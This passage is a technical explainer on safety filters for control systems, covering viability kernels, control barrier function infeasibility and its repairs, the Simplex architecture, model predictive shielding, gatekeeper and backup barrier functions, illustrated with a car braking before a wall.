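Suppose a designer believes that the car's brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared when they actually deliver 5. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop, but the computed set requires 12.5. This set is an inner approximation, and using it causes only some unnecessary braking. If the designer believes that the brakes deliver 6.25, the set requires only 8 metres and is an outer approximation. A filter using it would accept a car with 9 metres left, which is certain to crash. Outer approximations are still useful for diagnosis, because any state outside one is unrecoverable.

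According to *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), every controlled invariant subset of the safe set is an inner approximation, and the set left after any finite number of deletion rounds is an outer one. Stopping the algorithm early therefore leaves a set that is unsafe to use. In the example above, the set left after two rounds would still include a car at distance 5 with speed 3.

A filter can always keep the system inside an inner approximation only if that set is also controlled invariant. For example, removing the state where the car is parked at distance 0 from the grid kernel leaves only recoverable states, but a car at distance 1 with speed 1 then has no action that keeps it in the set.

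Published accounts differ on whether a grid approximates the kernel from inside or outside. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes an algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre that approximates the kernel from outside and generally includes some lost states. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes a grid algorithm that gives an inner approximation under certain technical assumptions. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that at a finite resolution the result may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

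When the next state falls between grid points, the way an algorithm rounds it affects which states are classified as recoverable. Rounding the car's position towards the wall is cautious, rounding away from it is optimistic, and rounding to the nearest point can err either way. These errors shrink as the grid gets finer, but a fine grid requires too much computation for high-dimensional systems. *A Quantitative Approach* uses a method that overestimates the set of lost states at any resolution, so the direction of the error is known.

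The result also depends on the starting set. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) shows that the standard computation recovers the kernel if it starts from an overestimate of the recoverable states. The computation only removes states, so it can't add a recoverable state that was missing from the starting set.

### Searching for a simple shape

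Designers can avoid the grid by looking for a controlled invariant set with a simple shape, such as the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a positive definite matrix. For a linear system x' = Ax, xᵀPx changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so the ellipsoid is forward invariant if this rate is never positive. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) writes this as a condition on the matrix AᵀP + PA, which a computer can handle by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. For 13 state variables, P contains only 91 distinct numbers.

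For the car, let the controller imitate a spring centred 10 metres from the wall, with u = −0.5(p − 10). The ellipse

(p − 10)²/100 + v²/50 ≤ 1

is then forward invariant, and inside it the command never exceeds 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres from the wall it allows closing speeds up to about 7.1 metres per second, whereas the kernel allows 10. It also excludes every car more than 20 metres away, including parked ones, so a simple shape can leave out a lot of recoverable states.

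Sum-of-squares methods extend the search to systems whose equations are polynomials. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, so these methods look for a way to write it as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. This search is also a semidefinite program. *On Robust Controlled Invariants for Continuous-time Monotone Systems* (2024) cites 2014 work by Korda and colleagues that used semidefinite programming for polynomial systems.

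If the program proves that a set is controlled invariant, the set is an inner approximation of the recoverable set. If it finds no proof, a suitable set may still exist, perhaps with a more complicated shape. The amount of computation grows with the number of variables, though much more slowly than for a grid. A general polynomial of degree four has 2,380 coefficients in 13 variables and 135,751 in 40. Alan and De Schutter (2025), in *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, suggest using semidefinite programming only to find a small invariant set, which a backup policy can then enlarge.

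### How far learned value functions reach

Neural networks can approximate V from sampled states instead of a full grid. Feng and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with 13 state variables, which had to pass through a gate while staying within speed limits. Their network classified 3.73 per cent of the state space as safe. A statistical test verified a set covering 3.65 per cent, meaning that, with very high confidence, at most 1 per cent of the states in that set lead to a violation. The share is small mainly because gravity makes most random starts exceed the vertical speed limit. Two competing learned methods produced no verifiable safe set, although one of them had classified 68 per cent of the space as safe.

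The same method reached 80 dimensions on a benchmark with one uncontrolled variable and 79 controlled ones. It classified 2.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 25.6 per cent for a reinforcement-learning method. The benchmark has an exact answer for comparison because it breaks down into simpler parts. For the same reason, this result is weaker evidence than the drone result about robots whose variables all affect one another.

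Error rates like these also depend on the denominator. In another test, two cars had to pass each other in a narrow gap, and every start was safe by construction. Feng and colleagues' controller failed in only 286 of 100,000 trials. Their false-positive rate is the share of failures that began from a start the network had classified as safe, and it was 100 per cent because the network had classified every start as safe. Lee and colleagues instead take the states classified as safe and report the share from which the learned controller fails. A better controller may be able to recover from some of those states.

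By that measure, *Contract2Reach* had an error rate of 3.04 per cent on a 40-dimensional version of the benchmark, while MPC-DeepReach had only 0.25 per cent. But *Contract2Reach* reproduced the boundary between safe and unsafe states better on 100 two-dimensional slices. It drew the wrong number of boundary curves on 27 per cent of the slices and never missed the boundary entirely, whereas MPC-DeepReach drew the wrong number on 72 per cent and no boundary on 9 per cent. Random samples rarely reveal these errors because such slices take up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space. The errors matter because a safety filter has to act at the boundary, and it computes its action from the gradient of V there.

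These sampled error rates don't guarantee that a learned set is an inner approximation, but a bound on the network's error would. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) provides such a bound by proving that the learned value is within some ε of the true one. The states with a learned value of at least ε then form an inner approximation, and those with a learned value of at least −ε form an outer one. For the car, if ε were half a metre, the inner approximation would include only states in which the network predicts at least half a metre to spare.

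## Does an infeasible optimisation mean that the state is lost?

An infeasible optimisation does not necessarily mean that the state is lost. A controller's optimisation may have no solution when the car could easily stop, and it may have one when a crash is certain. This is because feasibility depends on the inequality that the designer wrote down, whereas recoverability depends only on the machine, its actuators and the safe set.

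Take the high-order condition for the car and the wall, with both gains equal to κ:

u + 2κv + κ²p ≥ 0.

The car approaches at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it can stop in time if it is at least 10 metres away. At that speed, the condition requires braking of at least 20κ − κ²p.

| Distance | κ | Braking demanded | CBF-QP | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
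| 16 m | 1 | 4 m/s² | feasible | yes |
| 12 m | 1 | 8 m/s² | infeasible | yes |
| 8 m | 4 | none | feasible | no |
| 4 m | 4 | 16 m/s² | infeasible | no |

At 12 metres with κ = 1, full braking would stop the car 2 metres short of the wall, but the solver returns no action. At 8 metres with κ = 4, the car can no longer stop in time, yet the condition permits every admissible action, including full acceleration towards the wall. If the nominal policy coasts, the filter doesn't intervene until the car is 5 metres from the wall, and the problem becomes infeasible at about 4.7 metres. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. The κ = 4 case fits Kim's simulations, in which high gains led to many collisions and few solver failures.

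Tuning κ doesn't remove the mismatch. With κ = 1.7, the problem at 10 metres per second is feasible from almost exactly 10 metres, which is the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, but the problem is feasible from 22.

### A bad set or a bad function

Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of infeasibility. Infeasibility is intrinsic if the set is not controlled invariant, and representational if the set is controlled invariant but the chosen h or α makes the barrier condition impossible to satisfy at some state in the set.

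Lin and colleagues test for the two causes in order. The designer first applies the boundary test for controlled invariance. If the set fails, the infeasibility is intrinsic, and no function that describes the same set can be a CBF, whatever the choice of α. If the set passes, the designer checks the barrier condition throughout the set. If the condition fails anywhere, the infeasibility is representational, and a different h or α may repair it. If it holds everywhere, h is a valid CBF. Lin and colleagues concede that these checks can be as hard as verifying a CBF.

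Their representational example is the system

x' = νx(1 − x²) + xu, with u between −ν/4 and ν/4,

where ν is a positive constant and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. The drift is zero at both ends, so the system can sit there with u = 0, and the set is controlled invariant. But with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = νh/4, no admissible action satisfies the barrier condition when the size of x is between about 0.42 and 0.83. In that range the drift pushes the state outwards faster than α permits, and the actuator is too weak to slow it down enough. The drift then fades before the state gets to the boundary, so nothing bad happens. In the simulation, the state stayed in the safe set while the problem was infeasible.

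Doubling the gain to νh/2 makes the condition satisfiable everywhere. Changing the function can also work. With α(h) = 3νh/8, the function 1 − x² fails, but 1 − x⁴, which describes the same set, is valid.

In the intrinsic example, the vehicle left the corridor even under full braking. Lin and colleagues also simulated an attempted repair, switching the controller from κ = 4 to κ = 8 when the problem first became infeasible. The problem became feasible again for a while, but the vehicle still left the corridor. The same switch would be worse for the car at the wall. The problem with κ = 4 becomes infeasible at about 4.7 metres, but with κ = 8 it requires no braking until about 2.5 metres, so after the switch the car could release its brakes and coast.

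This test classifies a set, so it can't show whether a particular state is lost. The region p ≥ 0 fails the first stage, yet it includes a car parked 50 metres away, which is recoverable. To judge a single state, the designer needs the viability kernel or an approximation of it. For the car, the kernel is the braking set, p ≥ v²/(2a).

### Would stronger actuators help?

The invariance authority demand, which is at most 1 exactly when a set is controlled invariant, shows how far other sets fall short. At a boundary point, let δ_f be the speed at which the drift carries the state inwards, negative if it carries it outwards, and let δ_u be the most inward speed that the admissible actions can add. The demand at that point is

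- 0, if δ_f ≥ 0;
- −δ_f/δ_u, if δ_f < 0 and δ_u > 0;
- infinite, if δ_f < 0 and δ_u = 0.

The demand for the whole set is the largest value on its boundary, or the limit that the values approach.

*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives the example of a system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the safe set x ≤ 2. At x = 2 the drift moves the state outwards at speed 2, so the actuator would have to push back with 2 to keep the state in the set, but it can push with only 1. An engineer can double the actuator's strength or shrink the set to x ≤ 1.

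For the region p ≥ 0 in front of the wall, only the second option exists. Braking adds nothing to p' at the wall, so δ_u is zero and the option's demand is infinite.

For the braking set, h = p − v²/(2a) changes at the rate v(1 − u/a) while the car approaches. The drift contributes v, which is negative, and full braking contributes −v. The demand is therefore 1 at any approach speed, so the brakes are just strong enough. If the designer computes the stopping distance with a braking strength b instead of the car's actual strength a, the demand is b/a. With a = 5 and b = 4, the demand is 0.8, and the set stays controlled invariant even if the brakes lose a fifth of their strength. With b = 6.25, the demand is 1.25, and the set would be controlled invariant only if the brakes were a quarter stronger.

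### Constraints that conflict

A machine usually has several constraints, and having a CBF for each one doesn't guarantee that any action satisfies them all. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a vehicle in a corner between two walls. Its position is (q₁, q₂), the safe region is q₁ ≤ −γ|q₂|, and the walls meet at the origin. The vehicle can accelerate by up to 1 unit in each coordinate direction. Each wall has a valid CBF, based on the distance the vehicle needs to avoid that wall alone.

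Now let γ = 0.75 and let the vehicle move straight towards the corner at speed 1, from 0.29 units away. The condition for each wall requires it to brake fully and steer fully to one side, but the two walls require opposite sides. Satisfying both conditions would take a deceleration of 1.75 along its line to the corner, and the vehicle's maximum is 1.

This state is lost. The vehicle needs half a unit to stop its motion towards the corner, so it will break through one wall or the other. A state can be recoverable with respect to each wall separately but not with respect to both together, so the intersection of two controlled invariant sets need not be controlled invariant.

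Other conflicts can make the optimisation infeasible even when the state is safe. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, consider controllers that also enforce a control Lyapunov function, a quantity that has to shrink as the system approaches its target. If a car is parked at the wall and its target lies behind the wall, the safety and Lyapunov conditions contradict each other and the problem is infeasible, although the car is safe where it is. Designers commonly relax such conditions with slack variables.

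Zinage and Bakolas also point out that a program can be infeasible because it is stricter than the specification. If a robot may be in either of two overlapping rooms, a program that imposes the barrier conditions of both rooms can be infeasible where a program for one room would have a solution. They propose encoding the target, the safe set and the actuator limits in a single function, and show that the resulting quadratic program is feasible whenever such a function exists.

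### Repairs that shrink the set

Fixing an intrinsic failure requires stronger actuators or a smaller set. The most direct way to shrink the set is to restrict the domain, as the braking set does for the car.

A designer who prefers the linear high-order condition can restrict the speed instead. Suppose the car never approaches faster than S. The condition then has an admissible solution throughout the set where p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −κp, provided that

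κ ≤ a/S.

The condition is hardest to meet on the edge v = −κp, where it requires braking of κ times the approach speed, which is at most κS. For a top speed of 10 metres per second and maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, κ can be at most 0.5. Any Lipschitz controller that satisfies the condition and respects the speed limit makes the restricted set forward invariant. With κ = 0.5, the car has to be at least 20 metres away at its top speed and 10 metres away at half that speed, although it needs only 10 and 2.5 metres to stop.

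Agrawal and Panagou's input-constrained CBF builds the smaller set step by step. Start with b₀ = h and define

bᵢ₊₁(x) = the smallest value of ∇bᵢ(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αᵢ(bᵢ(x)), over all admissible u.

After N steps, let C* be the set where b₀, b₁, …, b_N are all at least zero. The last function, b_N, is an input-constrained CBF if at every state in C* some admissible action satisfies

∇b_N(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α_N(b_N(x)).

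Any Lipschitz controller that always chooses such an action keeps the system in C* forever. This works because the recursion takes the smallest value over the admissible actions. At a point of C* where an earlier bᵢ is zero, bᵢ₊₁ ≥ 0 therefore means that no admissible action can make bᵢ fall, so the controller only has to keep the last function nonnegative.

In the wall example, b₀ = p, and since u doesn't appear in p', the next function is b₁ = v + α₀(p). If the designer chooses α₀(p) = √(2ap), then b₁ ≥ 0 describes the braking set exactly. With α₀(p) = κp and no speed limit, the final check fails for fast cars, and the designer has to choose another α₀ or add another step. High-order CBFs are a special case of this construction.

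Agrawal and Panagou tested the method on adaptive cruise control, with a required gap of 1.8 seconds and braking limited to a quarter of gravitational acceleration. They chose N = 2 and picked the class-K functions arbitrarily, then searched C* numerically for the state with the least margin in the final condition. The smallest margin they found was positive, at 2.33. This result is weaker than a proof because the search problem is not convex, so a standard solver can miss a state with a smaller margin.

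In the simulation, the new controller started braking at 2.9 seconds and kept the required gap. A standard controller started braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the braking limit at 5.9 seconds and then let the gap fall below the required distance. The standard controller computed its action without the limit and clipped it afterwards, so the simulation shows that planning for the limit helps, but not how the new method compares with others that also plan for it.

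The construction can remove intrinsic infeasibility because it replaces the set, but it can also exclude recoverable states. In the cruise-control problem, speed appears in h itself, so b₁ ≥ 0 requires the first condition to hold even if the car accelerates as hard as it can. This excludes some states in which braking would have been safe.

### Repairs that change the gain

If the set is sound, the designer can leave it alone and change how fast h may fall. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, let the optimiser choose the rate together with the action:

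minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + P(ω − ω₀)², subject to h' ≥ −ωα(h) and u admissible.

(Their version multiplies the first term by one half.) Here ω₀ is the preferred multiplier and P is the penalty for departing from it. At every state with h > 0, a large enough ω weakens the condition enough for the problem to have a solution. When h = 0, α(h) is also zero, so ω has no effect. Zeng and colleagues therefore guarantee feasibility at each interior state but say that the system can still become unsafe later.

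Their cruise-control simulation contains examples of both errors described at the start of this section. The car started 100 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 16 metres per second. When it started at 30 or 32 metres per second, the standard program became infeasible. With ω₀ = 1 and a penalty of 10⁸, the optimal-decay program remained feasible and the car stayed safe, so those starting states were not lost. With a penalty of 100, the car that started at 32 metres per second became unsafe after about 4 seconds. At that penalty, raising ω adds little to the objective compared with braking, so the optimiser raises ω and the gap shrinks.

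The optimal-decay program can't guarantee feasibility on a set that isn't controlled invariant. For the earlier car at 12 metres with κ = 1, the high-order condition can be written as ψ' ≥ −ωψ, where ψ = v + p. Full braking satisfies it with ω = 2.5. If the penalty on ω is large, the car brakes fully, but ψ still reaches zero after 0.55 seconds. The car is then 7.2 metres from the wall at 7.2 metres per second, and the condition requires braking of 7.2 metres per second squared for every ω. The program is infeasible again, though the car needs only 5.2 metres to stop.

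Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, prove a stronger result, but their proof requires unlimited actuators. They require ω to be non-negative. If the drift makes h rise at every boundary state where the action has no effect on h', the program is feasible throughout the set, including the boundary. If the functions involved are smooth enough, the resulting controller is Lipschitz and keeps the system in the set forever.

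In their example of representational infeasibility, a particle moves between walls at x = −1 and x = 1, and the controller can apply any force. The function for the high-order condition is h = −2xx' + 2(1 − x²). At x = 0, the force drops out of h', which equals −2(x')². With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes −2(x')² ≥ −4, which fails at any speed above about 1.41. The problem is then infeasible even though the particle is as far as possible from both walls and the available force is unlimited. Allowing ω to grow with the particle's speed removes the failure.

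Two other methods vary the gain over time. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, multiply the class-K functions by penalty functions that have dynamics of their own. In the simplest case the condition has the form

h' ≥ −π(t)α(h), with π' = ν,

where the controller chooses ν as well as u. High-order CBFs constrain the penalty and control Lyapunov functions stabilise it. The method is meant for actuator limits that change over time, and Xiao and colleagues demonstrate it on a cruise-control problem with different road surfaces and slipping tyres.

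Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, adapt the parameters θ of the class-K function during operation:

h' ≥ −α(h; θ), with a rule for θ' that the designer supplies.

If the rule for adjusting the rate-tunable gains meets certain conditions, checked at each state, several barrier conditions continue to have a common solution over time. Adjusting the gains can thus also resolve conflicts between constraints, if the gains caused them.

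Changing the outermost gain can fix only representational infeasibility, since that gain has no effect at the boundary. The inner gain of a high-order CBF is different because it helps define the set. For the car at 12 metres, raising κ from 1 to 1.5 enlarges the set v ≥ −κp and reduces the required braking from 8 to 3 metres per second squared. But if the car brakes only as hard as the condition requires, the required braking exceeds the limit of 5 metres per second squared after about 0.2 seconds, and the problem becomes infeasible again. An adaptive rule therefore has to keep later problems feasible as well as the current one.

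### Repairs for several constraints

Breeden and Panagou prevent conflicts by designing each CBF as if the actuators were weaker than they are. For the vehicle in the corner, the real limits are |u₁| ≤ 1 and |u₂| ≤ 1. The designer pretends that they are

|u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 2/(1 + √2) ≈ 0.83,

and designs a CBF for each wall separately. The unused strength is then available for combining the two responses. The theorem also requires the CBFs to be non-interfering, which means that the directions in which the action affects any two of them are at most 90 degrees apart. Under these conditions, some action within the real limits always satisfies every barrier condition at once.

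With γ = 0.75, the walls meet at about 106 degrees and the theorem applies. The new CBFs require a vehicle moving straight towards the corner at speed 1 to be at least 0.60 units away, which is more than the 0.5 it needs to stop. With γ = 1.25, the corner is sharper than a right angle and the CBFs interfere. They would allow the same approach from 0.48 units, which is slightly too close to stop in time. Breeden and Panagou fix this by adding a third constraint, q₁ ≤ 0, whose CBF slows the vehicle earlier.

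The general algorithm looks for states where the boundaries of at least two control barrier function (CBF) sets meet and no admissible action satisfies all the corresponding CBF conditions. It groups these states into clusters, adds a new CBF that excludes one cluster, and repeats. When applied to a rotating body whose instrument had to avoid pointing in two forbidden directions, the algorithm found two such clusters.

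If the algorithm finishes, the remaining set is controlled invariant. The final controller is a quadratic program that is feasible everywhere in that set. Much like the optimal-decay program, it has an adjustable multiplier δₖ ≥ 1 on each gain. The added CBFs resolve the intrinsic conflicts, and the multipliers resolve the representational ones. The algorithm may instead remove every state, or add so many CBFs that the computation becomes impractical.

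*Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) merges the constraints into one function. The controller chooses how the control input changes, so the input itself becomes part of the state. A limit such as u ≤ 5 then becomes a barrier function, 5 − u. A soft minimum, a smooth approximation of the smallest of several numbers, combines these functions with the safety constraints. The resulting optimisation is feasible and keeps the enlarged state in the set that the combined function defines. This set accounts for the actuator limits, so the method can address intrinsic conflicts as well as representational ones. However, it gives no guarantee for a car that starts outside the set, even if the car could still stop.

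## How does a backup policy keep a safe action available?

A designer can choose a fallback in advance, such as braking to a standstill, and let the nominal policy act only if the fallback would still work from the state the machine ends up in. The machine then always has a safe, admissible action available, without anyone computing the viability kernel. In the example of the car and the wall, the nominal policy may keep driving as long as full braking would still stop the car in time.

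The fallback, called a backup policy, brings the machine to a terminal set, which is a small set of states where the machine can stay safely forever, such as being parked.

### Origins in factory software

The idea grew out of a problem with software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. Running three copies of a program and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one copy, the two old copies outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, those copies outvote the old one even when the new version has a bug.

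The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues pairs a new controller with a simple, trusted safety controller that can take over. The two controllers may give different commands, as long as both meet the requirements. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members changed the control software and inserted bugs. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the architecture to a machine that deposits thin films during semiconductor manufacturing.

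*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It identifies the switching logic as the main design challenge, because an instructor who waits until the car is nearly at the wall is too late to help. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) proposes that the system execute a command from the complex controller only if the simple controller can still stabilise the resulting state. This rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether the command itself is correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is backed up by a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

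Systems that check a controller during operation and override it when necessary are now called run-time assurance systems. Simplex is still in use, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it from control to perception.

### The states a backup policy can save

Let φ(t, x) be the state that the machine reaches after following the backup policy for a time t from state x. The terminal set has to lie inside the safe set and be forward invariant under the backup policy. For a horizon T, the policy's recoverable set is

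R(T) is the set of states x for which φ(t, x) is safe for every t from 0 to T and φ(T, x) is in the terminal set.

A computer can test whether a state belongs to R(T) by simulating the backup policy from that state. This test doesn't need a grid over all the other states, so it avoids the exponential computation needed to find the kernel.

R(T) is controlled invariant, which one can prove in four steps:

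1. Start at any x in R(T) and follow the backup policy for a time s, no longer than T. Call the new state y.
2. Keep following the backup policy from y. For the next T − s, the machine is on the rest of the trajectory that began at x, so it stays safe and arrives in the terminal set.
3. The terminal set is forward invariant under the backup policy, so the machine stays there, and therefore stays safe, for another s.
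4. From y, the backup policy has now kept the machine safe for a total time T and left it in the terminal set. So y is also in R(T).

Repeating the argument shows that the machine never leaves R(T) under the backup policy. Since the policy uses only admissible actions, R(T) is controlled invariant, and every state in it is recoverable. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) give a shorter version of this proof and credit the result to earlier work by Gurriet and colleagues.

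For the car, let the backup policy always accelerate away from the wall at 5 metres per second squared, which is full braking while the car approaches. The terminal set consists of cars in front of the wall that are standing still or moving away. A car approaching at speed s stops after s/5 seconds and travels s²/10 metres in that time. It is therefore in R(T) exactly when

p ≥ s²/10 and s ≤ 5T.

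The condition on distance is the same one that defines the viability kernel. The condition on speed comes only from the horizon. With a horizon of 2 seconds, R(T) includes speeds up to 10 metres per second, and with 1 second only up to 5. A car approaching at 8 metres per second from a kilometre away is in no danger, but it is outside R(1) because a one-second simulation ends before the car has stopped. A filter with a one-second horizon therefore also limits the car's speed to 5 metres per second.

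A larger terminal set can make up for a shorter horizon. Chen and colleagues prove that using R(T₁) as the terminal set with a horizon of T₂ gives R(T₁ + T₂). If an engineer has verified R(1) for the car in advance, simulating one more second covers speeds up to 10 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between work done before operation and work done during it. They add that longer simulated trajectories are more sensitive to noise.

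The terminal set depends on the machine. A car can park and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its terminal set may be a circle it can keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues also give the example of a spacecraft that can coast around another on an elliptical path, at a safe distance, without firing its engines.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses a backup policy to protect a robot from the mistakes of a learned nominal policy. At every step, the filter does the following:

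1. Predict the state that the nominal action leads to.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the terminal set without leaving the safe set, apply the nominal action.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

If the current state is in the backup policy's recoverable set, the next state will be too. The robot takes the nominal action only if it passes the check, meaning it leads to a state in the set. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup policy, which keeps it in the set. By induction, a robot that starts in the set stays safe forever.

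The car in the earlier example is 10.5 metres from the wall, approaching at 10 metres per second, and its nominal policy is to coast. Coasting for one more step would make a crash unavoidable, so the filter brakes fully. After a second of braking, the car is 3 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second. It can now coast for one step, because that leaves it 2.5 metres from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop. The filter returns control to the nominal policy for that step and then brakes the car to a halt at the wall.

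As this example shows, the filter can return control before the machine has stopped. It also switches abruptly between the two policies, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant for passengers.

Bastani builds the backup policy from a recovery policy, which brings the robot to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a running robot, the recovery policy slows it to a standstill and the equilibrium policy keeps it upright. With only the equilibrium policy, a filter would have to keep the robot at its equilibria. Standing upright is an unstable equilibrium, so a tiny push could topple a robot that merely holds its equilibrium action. Bastani therefore uses a feedback controller for unstable equilibria and computes a region around each one in which the controller is guaranteed to keep the robot safe. This region becomes the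 terminal set.

The recovery policy doesn't need its own safety proof, since the filter simulates it before relying on it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this to allow backup controllers that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. If such a controller fails to find a new safe trajectory, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check. Bastani notes that if computation is too slow to finish a check in time, the filter can treat the check as failed.

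### Gatekeeper and later switching times

Model predictive shielding always tests the backup policy after a single nominal step, which can be too early. Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry on a two-way road. The oncoming lane is clear for now, but the car can stay indefinitely only in its own lane, so its backup policy is to pull back in. It has no room to do so during the 8 seconds it takes to pass the lorry. Model predictive shielding therefore makes the car pull back in behind the lorry before those 8 seconds begin, even though it could safely finish overtaking and pull in ahead.

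A method called gatekeeper avoids this by searching over switching times. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, set out the theory. Each time the method runs, it does the following:

1. Take the trajectory that the nominal policy plans over a search horizon.
2. For each possible switching time, build a candidate trajectory that follows the nominal plan until then and the backup policy afterwards.
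3. Count a candidate as valid if it stays in the safe set and reaches the terminal set within a fixed time after the switch.
4. Commit to the valid candidate with the latest switching time. If no candidate is valid, keep following the trajectory committed earlier.

Every committed trajectory is safe forever. The computer checks only a finite part of it, but that part ends in the terminal set, where the backup policy keeps the machine safe from then on. Gatekeeper replaces a committed trajectory only with another valid one, so the machine always has a safe trajectory to follow. When the car is alongside the lorry, switching to the backup policy immediately would steer it into the lorry, so the committed trajectory takes the car past the lorry before switching.

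More generally, Agrawal and Panagou choose the switching time that minimises the cost of departing from the nominal plan. If the cost is the time spent off the plan, this is usually the latest valid time. They also bound how much better any other plan could do. If the search horizon is 10 seconds and gatekeeper switches after 8, it departs from the nominal plan for at most 2 seconds within the horizon, so no other plan could shorten the departure by more than that.

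*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper with only one switching time to test. If that time is among the ones gatekeeper searches, gatekeeper accepts the nominal action whenever model predictive shielding does. It may also accept the action in other cases, such as that of the overtaking car. But a search horizon of 6 seconds would be too short for the car to get past the lorry, so gatekeeper, like model predictive shielding, would make it pull back in. Searching further ahead does not help in front of the wall, because coasting only makes it harder to stop.

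### Backup control barrier functions

A backup CBF doesn't switch between two policies. It uses the backup policy to write the constraints of a CBF-QP. The steps are:

1. Simulate the backup policy from the current state for a time T.
2. Calculate how each point on the simulated trajectory would move if the current state changed slightly.
3. Write a barrier condition for each of many points along the trajectory, and one more to keep its endpoint in the terminal set.
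4. Solve the quadratic program and apply its action.

The second step requires a sensitivity matrix, Q(t) = ∂φ(t, x)/∂x. It starts as the identity matrix and obeys

Q' = (∂f_b/∂x)Q,

where f_b is the dynamics with the backup policy plugged in and the derivative is evaluated along the simulated trajectory. For a point at time τ along the trajectory, write φ for φ(τ, x). The barrier condition is then

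∇h(φ)·[Q(τ)(f(x) + g(x)u) − f_b(φ)] ≥ −α(h(φ)).

The left side is the rate at which the predicted safety margin changes at a fixed future moment. The term f_b(φ) is subtracted because that moment gets closer as time passes. The endpoint always stays T ahead of the present, so its condition omits this term. It also replaces h with the function that describes the terminal set.

For the car, the predicted position after τ seconds of backup is p + vτ + 2.5τ². Raising the current velocity v by 1 metre per second would raise this position by τ metres, so the condition becomes

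(u − 5)τ + α(p + vτ + 2.5τ²) ≥ 0.

The action u now appears at every future point because braking immediately changes where the car is heading. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a mild controllability condition, backup constraints generally have relative degree one, so designers don't need a high-order control barrier function (CBF).

The quadratic program also has a solution at every state in R(T). For the car, u = 5 makes the first term zero, and the predicted position is never negative there. In general, following the backup policy leaves the prediction unchanged, so the margin at each future moment stays the same and every condition along the trajectory holds. The endpoint condition also holds if, for the chosen α, the backup policy satisfies the barrier condition throughout the terminal set.

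Suppose a car is 12 metres from the wall and approaching at 10 metres per second, with T = 2 seconds and α(h) = h. The tightest condition is the one 2 seconds ahead, when the backup policy would leave the car 2 metres from the wall. This condition is 2(u − 5) + 2 ≥ 0, so the car has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. From the same state, the high-order condition with both gains equal to 1 required 8 and was infeasible. A larger gain in the backup CBF would delay the braking, but the car would stay in R(T) as long as the computer enforces the conditions continuously.

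The endpoint condition is u + v + 10 ≥ 0. When the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, this condition prevents it from speeding up, even a kilometre from the wall, because a faster car could not stop within the simulated 2 seconds.

These calculations take time. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues point out in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) that for a system with n state variables, the computer must integrate n + n² equations at every step. That is 6 equations for the car and 182 for a drone with 13 variables. The quadratic program can take even longer because it has a constraint for every sampled point. For a quadrotor model with 16 variables, Chen and colleagues needed about 5 milliseconds for the integration and 28 for the quadratic program.

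Van Wijk and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only mixtures of the nominal and backup actions,

u = (1 − μ)u_nom + μu_b, with μ between 0 and 1.

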